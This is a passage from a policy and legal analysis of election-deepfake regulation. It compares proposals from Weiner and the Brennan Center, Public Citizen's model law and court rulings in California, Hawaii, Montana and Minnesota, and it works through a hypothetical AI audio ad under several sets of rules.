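The first half of the 2025 reply has held up well. AB 2839 was too broad, and Mendez's objections about likely harm and unlimited plaintiffs have nothing to do with labels. The prediction about leeway has held up less well. If every compelled label faces strict scrutiny, a disclosure law must pass the same test as a ban, and the main legal reason for preferring disclosure disappears.

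That part of the August ruling is open to doubt. The precedents Mendez relied on involved notices at pregnancy centers, statements by professional fundraisers and reports by social media companies, not campaign ads. In his October order, he had recognized a less strict standard for political disclosures, which the Ninth Circuit had applied in *Smith v. Helzer* (2024). A different judge could follow that case for an ad by a candidate or PAC and still agree with Mendez about comedians.

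The judge's reason for refusing to rewrite the law slightly helps the case for labels. He objected that the surviving rules would single out certain speakers "rather than broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled." A general labeling rule would avoid that objection. The trigger that Weiner and his co-authors propose would also avoid it, because it depends on whether a reasonable viewer would come away with a significantly different understanding of what happened, regardless of whether the fake helps or hurts the candidate.

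Two later rulings are less encouraging. Hawaii's Act 191 banned recklessly distributing deceptive election ads that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, but exempted anyone who labeled the ad. The label had to appear throughout a video in the largest type used, and edited media had to cite the original. The restrictions applied each election year from February until the general election. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on January 30, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

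Park's main reasons were that Hawaii had not shown why rebuttals, voter education and existing laws were inadequate, and that the law was vague about what counted as a risk of harm. She did not need to hold that the label was compelled speech. Although the law exempted labeled material, she treated it as a restriction on the content of speech and applied strict scrutiny. Any state that writes its disclosure rule as an exception to a ban could face the same test.

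The Montana case is harder to dismiss because it involved a political committee, the kind of speaker Weiner and Norden thought a state could most safely regulate. The committee, Accountability in State Government, had sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under a 2025 law that, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content. The state's campaign regulator opened an investigation.

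Just before the hearing, the regulator decided that the flyers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), an announcement by the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The court still barred enforcement against the committee and its treasurer on September 16, 2026, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on the lawsuit-tracking site AI Challenge Watch. The court found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

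So even a paid political committee can defeat a labeling law. But Montana's law, like California's, made the mistake of regulating only unflattering fakes, and it also combined disclosure rules with a ban. None of these three cases involved a simple requirement to label all realistic fakes in paid ads, whichever side they favor. Weiner's prediction could still prove right about a law like that, but it now has less support than when he and his co-authors made it.

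### The problem of satire

Weiner and his co-authors conceded in 2025 that a "well-crafted exemption" for satire might have been appropriate in California because satire is less likely to deceive. That is surely true in general, but less so of the video that started the litigation. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos for authentic ones, and California had argued that a voter could have taken the Harris parody for a real ad.

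Exempting satire and requiring labels on it therefore both have drawbacks. If a legislature exempts satire, people who spread deceptive fakes will say they were joking, and a regulator or judge will have to decide what counts as satire. AB 2655 exempted satire but did not define it. If the legislature instead requires satirists to label their work, it faces Mendez's objection that explaining a joke ruins it. Montana's regulator concluded that pride flags pasted onto campaign photos were satire only after months and a federal lawsuit, which suggests that an exemption alone gives speakers limited reassurance.

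The exemption is still the better choice. It will let some dishonest fakes through, but the alternative would burden political humor, which courts protect most strongly. Limiting the law to paid ads would reduce the problem further, because most satire is not an ad. Kohls's video imitated an ad, but Mendez did not regard it as an actual one.

### Whether labels work

All of this assumes that labels do some good. Weiner and his co-authors still have the concerns raised in the 2023 brief, that viewers may miss labels, people may remove them, and nobody may enforce the rules. To discourage removal, they suggest watermarks, which are invisible signals that identify a file as AI-made, and a rule against removing them. They concede that people will still find ways to remove visible disclaimers.

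Labels also depend on people being honest enough to add them. Whoever arranged the fake Biden call would not have included a disclaimer revealing that it was fake, so a labeling law could at most have given prosecutors one more charge to bring afterward.

In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people political ads with and without AI disclaimers and found that the disclaimers lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the ad. This effect may usefully deter deception, but it also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI and gives their lawyers evidence that labels don't just neutrally inform viewers.

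In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many participants who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake. The videos were not campaign ads, and voters with firm views of a candidate may react differently. But if the result carries over to politics, even a label that every viewer notices would not prevent all of the damage.

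## What he recommends that states enact, and how it would be enforced

The February 2025 report comes closer to a blueprint for a state law than anything else Weiner has put his name to. Panditharatne and colleagues addressed both Congress and the states, but they expected states to play a major part whatever the federal government did.

### Labels

A political ad would need a label if its images or sound were digitally created or substantially altered and would give a reasonable person a significantly different understanding of what really happened. As in the 2023 brief, the requirement would apply even if no AI was used. Weiner and his co-authors accept that this threshold will miss some harmful material, because they think labels would mean nothing to voters if almost every ad had one.

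Weiner recommends a short, plain label, such as the one in New York's election law: "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated." Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, objects that voters can't tell from such labels whether the content is false, only that it was manipulated. Goldberg would have ads disclose which moments are AI-generated. Voters would learn more from that, but a longer notice intrudes more on the speaker's message, which was one of Judge Mendez's objections in California.

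The duty to label would fall on candidates, parties, PACs and others who pay to persuade voters. It would also cover people whom campaigns pay to spread such content, such as hired influencers, but not ordinary people posting about politics. News coverage would generally be exempt. The proposal is less firm about exempting satire than the 2023 brief was, saying only that there "could be a case" for it.

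Large platforms would have to record in their public files of political ads whether each ad contains synthetic content. They might also have to detect and label some deceptive election content that nobody paid to promote, although Section 230 may prevent states from requiring that.

The report also covers chatbots, which the 2023 brief mentioned only in passing. Campaigns, parties and PACs would have to label both chatbots that talk with voters and automated social media accounts that pose as people, even accounts that only "like" posts. A chatbot can make promises that the candidate never endorsed and adjust its pitch using information about each voter. Bayar (2026) repeated the warning about unendorsed promises in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, published on the Brennan Center's site two days after the midterms, as campaigns' use of chatbots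 was growing.

### Bans

The proposed bans build on deceptive practices laws, which forbid knowingly spreading falsehoods about voting in order to keep people from voting. Several states have them. Weiner and his co-authors want Congress to pass one too, and they would add a separate ban on deepfakes. It would apply in the 60 days before an election to anyone who knowingly distributes digitally created or altered images, audio or video with intent to prevent, impede or deter someone from voting. The material would also have to falsely depict one of the following:

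- defects in or damage to voting machines, ballots, drop boxes or other equipment, or obstacles to using them;
- obstacles to reaching or using a polling place, including invented emergencies;
- an election worker preventing or hindering someone from voting.

The fake Biden call fits none of these, even though Weiner calls it a prime example of why regulation is urgent. It imitated a president giving advice and depicted no obstacle to voting. To cover it, a state would have to treat it as a lie about when or how to vote, which is debatable because telling Democrats that their vote matters in November is closer to bad advice than to a false date.

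The authors are more hesitant about fabricated evidence of fraud, such as a video of officials destroying ballots. They say only that legislators should consider narrow bans on content that purports to show crimes in the casting or counting of votes. Weiner and Norden had said there was a strong case for banning such fakes.

The bans are also narrower than those in the 2023 brief because the 2025 recommendations drop the idea of banning fakes of candidates made by their opponents, as well as the tentative support for broader bans shortly before an election. The October 2024 injunction against California's AB 2839 may be part of the reason. But the program as a whole is broader and now includes chatbots, watermarks and the makers of AI tools.

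The proposal on toolmakers would make AI developers liable for designing or releasing a tool in order to suppress votes, even without proof that they knew a particular claim was false. It would cover someone who trains a chatbot on election lies, but it would do little about the mainstream products that worry the Brennan Center's testers. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran their spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. A company with weak safeguards is careless but does not intend to keep anyone from voting, so the report's separate proposal, that developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to voters, would suit that problem better.

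### Public Citizen's model law

Neither Weiner nor the Brennan Center appears to have published bill text for these recommendations. This gap matters because the California and Hawaii laws failed largely over drafting details.

Legislators who want ready-made text can use Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*. When a Montana committee asked in March 2024 for sample definitions of a deepfake, the Montana Legislature's *AI Elections Deepfake Synthetic Media Definition Examples* included the model law.

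The model law bans distributing a deceptive deepfake of a candidate or party within 90 days of an election unless it carries a label. Satire is exempt. Candidates can ask a court to stop the deepfake, and the state's election agency can impose fines of up to $1,000 in most cases and $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years.

Public Citizen's model law differs from the 2025 proposal in ways that matter in court. Weiner and his co-authors propose a plain duty to label, while the model law is a ban with an exception for labeled material. That structure led a judge in Hawaii to apply strict scrutiny. The model law also applies to ordinary people and covers those who merely should have known that an item was fake, a standard Minnesota abandoned in 2024. However, it gives speakers firmer protection for satire than the 2025 report does.

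The model law does not cover a fake of a county clerk or a burning polling place. It might not even have covered the fake Biden call, because it applies only to candidates and parties on the ballot, and Biden's name was not on New Hampshire's. The required label also doesn't match the law's definition, which includes fakes made with any digital technology. The label attributes the fake to artificial intelligence, so a campaign that used Photoshop would apparently have to say it used AI.

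### Who would enforce the rules

Panditharatne and colleagues recommend enforcing the ban on vote-suppressing deepfakes in several ways. Affected voters and groups such as voter assistance organizations could sue, and public authorities could bring their own cases. Attorneys general would also have to correct false information if election officials had been unable to do so adequately.

The authors are much vaguer about labels. They name no penalty for leaving one off and do not specify who would pursue the violation.

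State laws differ on who can bring a complaint. Goldberg reports that in Indiana only the affected candidate can, while New Mexico also allows complaints from the attorney general, local prosecutors, anyone depicted and voters' organizations. Goldberg favors letting local prosecutors bring them. The United States has roughly half a million elected positions, many in places with little local news coverage to expose a fake, and a candidate for a minor office may not be able to afford a lawyer.

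A lawsuit may take too long, whoever brings it. A campaign that wants an ad taken down must usually ask for an injunction as soon as it sues, before the sides exchange evidence. If it waits for proof of who made the ad and why, the election may be over. Goldberg considers 60 days a sensible pre-election window because it leaves time to begin a civil case, but many fakes will appear much closer to the election.

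The duty to issue corrections avoids this difficulty because an official can deny a false story without proving who started it. The States Project, a group that works to influence state legislatures, develops the idea in a model bill in *Ensure Voters Get Accurate Information*. The bill would require a state's chief election office to issue corrections through the media and online platforms in affected areas, and to recommend or take remedial steps such as keeping polls open longer. Unlike a later fine, longer hours would help voters who had stayed home because of a fake emergency.

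### *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*

In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, decided on August 20, 2026, three Eighth Circuit judges considered Minnesota's deceptive practices law, which is separate from the state's deepfake ban. The law is much like the ones Weiner and his co-authors want. It forbids people to spread information within 60 days of an election if they know it is materially false and intend to use it to keep someone from voting. The 2025 report cites Minnesota as a state with such a law, although its endnote refers to an older section of the state's code.

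The Minnesota Voters Alliance's case involved a legal argument rather than a deepfake. The group publicly argues that, under a clause in the state constitution about the restoration of civil rights, people convicted of felonies cannot vote until they finish their whole sentence, including supervised release. A state statute allows them to vote once they leave prison. The group sued to protect its right to keep making the argument, and Anoka County responded by seeking damages and an order to make it stop.

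Minnesota relied on the Supreme Court's footnote in *Mansky* about messages that mislead voters. Judge David Stras answered that a ban on such messages must still satisfy the First Amendment. He found no historical tradition of treating lies about voting as unprotected speech. He reasoned that fraud is unprotected because a victim relied on the lie and was harmed, whereas Minnesota's law applied even if nobody believed the message. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny.

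The law failed that test mainly because the state could reply to false claims instead of punishing them. Minnesota has contact details for everyone on supervised release and could call, text or email them about their rights. The judges also objected that "any person injured" could sue, which would let political opponents use lawsuits to harass the group. And they thought the law covered too little, since it forbade telling eligible people that they could not vote but allowed an ad telling 16-year-olds that they could.

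The judges criticized advance injunctions even more strongly. The law let a court block speech if there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to violate the law. This is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. With a 60-day window, even a temporary order could last until the speech no longer mattered.

Parts of this reasoning don't apply well to deepfakes. The judges worried that fact is hard to separate from opinion when both sides can point to a real legal text, but a fabricated video of a fire at a polling place doesn't raise that problem. A state also has no list of the people who have seen the video. However, the Eighth Circuit said that strict scrutiny applies to any regulation of false political speech, which would include the ban that Weiner and his co-authors propose. Their ban has a similar gap, since it covers fakes that discourage voting but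 not fakes that encourage ineligible people to vote.

The judges ordered a preliminary injunction only for the Alliance and its members, left the rules on intimidation and interference to the trial court, and gave no opinion on remedies other than advance injunctions. They also rejected the argument that the law was too vague. Their ruling binds federal trial courts in only seven states, and judges elsewhere may read *Mansky* more generously. Gardner and Cleland note that Mendez, while striking down California's law, suggested that narrow rules against false statements about the mechanics of voting could be constitutional.

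Private lawsuits are now the riskiest part of the 2025 enforcement plan, at least in the Eighth Circuit. A legislature could leave enforcement to public officials and require a judge to find that a recording is fake before ordering anyone to take it down. It could also require proof that the fake kept someone from voting, which would bring the offense closer to fraud. The R Street Institute described a 2025 Maryland bill that put deceptive synthetic media under the state's definition of fraud, but that label alone is unlikely to be enough, because Stras's reasoning depends on whether the lie caused harm.

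The duty to issue corrections fits the ruling best because it answers false speech with true speech and restricts nobody. But it also gives opponents of penalties an argument, since if attorneys general correct falsehoods quickly and well, a judge may ask why the state also needs to punish the people who spread them.

### Candidates' faces and AI tools

Josh Lawson complained that legislators had focused too much on fake images of candidates, which fairly describes much of the field. Public Citizen's *Tracker* defines election deepfakes as AI depictions of candidates meant to damage their reputations. According to Good Morning America, Lawson worried more about threats such as mass text messages, tailored to each voter, with a false notice that a polling place has moved.

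The 2025 report addresses much of this. None of its three banned categories requires a candidate to appear, and a deceptive practices law would apply even to a text message with no image. The report is less helpful on fake local news sites, another of Lawson's examples, because the label rule for ads covers images and sound but not written articles. Election offices need better security against phishing attacks, and the report separately recommends more funding and training for that.

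Gardner and Cleland object for a different reason. They argue that statutes should punish deception regardless of the technology used. In their view, using AI should not make lawful conduct illegal or excuse conduct that is already illegal. A rule against robocalls that give the wrong election date should apply equally whether the voice is cloned or a hired actor's. They would require knowing falsehood and intent to deceive, focus on campaigns and paid consultants, protect satire, and prefer disclosure where it is enough.

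Most of that is already in the Brennan Center's proposals, and the disagreement is over the rest. The proposed deepfake ban covers only "digitally created or altered" media, so it might not cover an unedited video of actors staging a fight at a polling place. The ban would be better if it dropped those words and prohibited the false depiction itself. The chatbot labels also depend on technology, but with better reason, because they are meant to keep voters from mistaking a machine for a person.

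The aftermath of the Biden call shows that general laws have gaps too. New Hampshire charged Steve Kramer, the consultant behind it, under existing laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025, after his lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. An AI statute that used the same definition of a candidate could have failed too. Federal regulators did fine Kramer $6 million under rules on disguising a caller's number.

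### One audio clip under four sets of rules

Suppose a PAC pays to run an online audio ad 40 days before a November general election. The ad uses AI to imitate a candidate's voice admitting to planning a tax increase that the candidate never proposed. It includes the spoken notice "This audio has been manipulated."

| Rules | How they apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The ban covers only video, and only within 30 days of an election | Lawful |
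| Minnesota | The ban covers audio, and absentee voting has begun. It has no exception for labels, but applies only if a reasonable listener would believe the candidate said this | Uncertain |
| California | AB 730 and AB 2355 allow the ad if the label takes the required form. AB 2839 might forbid it, but a judge has ruled that law unconstitutional | Probably lawful |
| 2025 proposal | The PAC must label the ad and has done so. The bans don't apply, because the clip depicts no obstacle to voting | Lawful |

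A PAC that used the wording Weiner and his co-authors recommend could still face prosecution in Minnesota, although it would have a strong constitutional defense after the August ruling. Kohls's video escaped the state's ban because he had labeled it "parody." "Manipulated" is weaker, since a listener might assume that someone had shortened or cleaned up a genuine recording. The label in The States Project's bill would be safer because it adds that the speech or conduct "did NOT occur."

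If the ad had no label, it would still be legal in Texas. Minnesota prosecutors would have a much stronger case. In California, the candidate could sue under AB 730, and the PAC would also be violating AB 2355. The PAC would also break the rule in the 2025 proposal, but a legislature would have to set the penalty.

The result would change again if the ad imitated the voice of a county election official announcing that a polling place had burned down. If the PAC meant to keep people from voting, the ad would fall under the ban on vote-suppressing deepfakes, and the 2025 report proposes no exception to that ban for labeled ads. The Texas deepfake law still would not apply.
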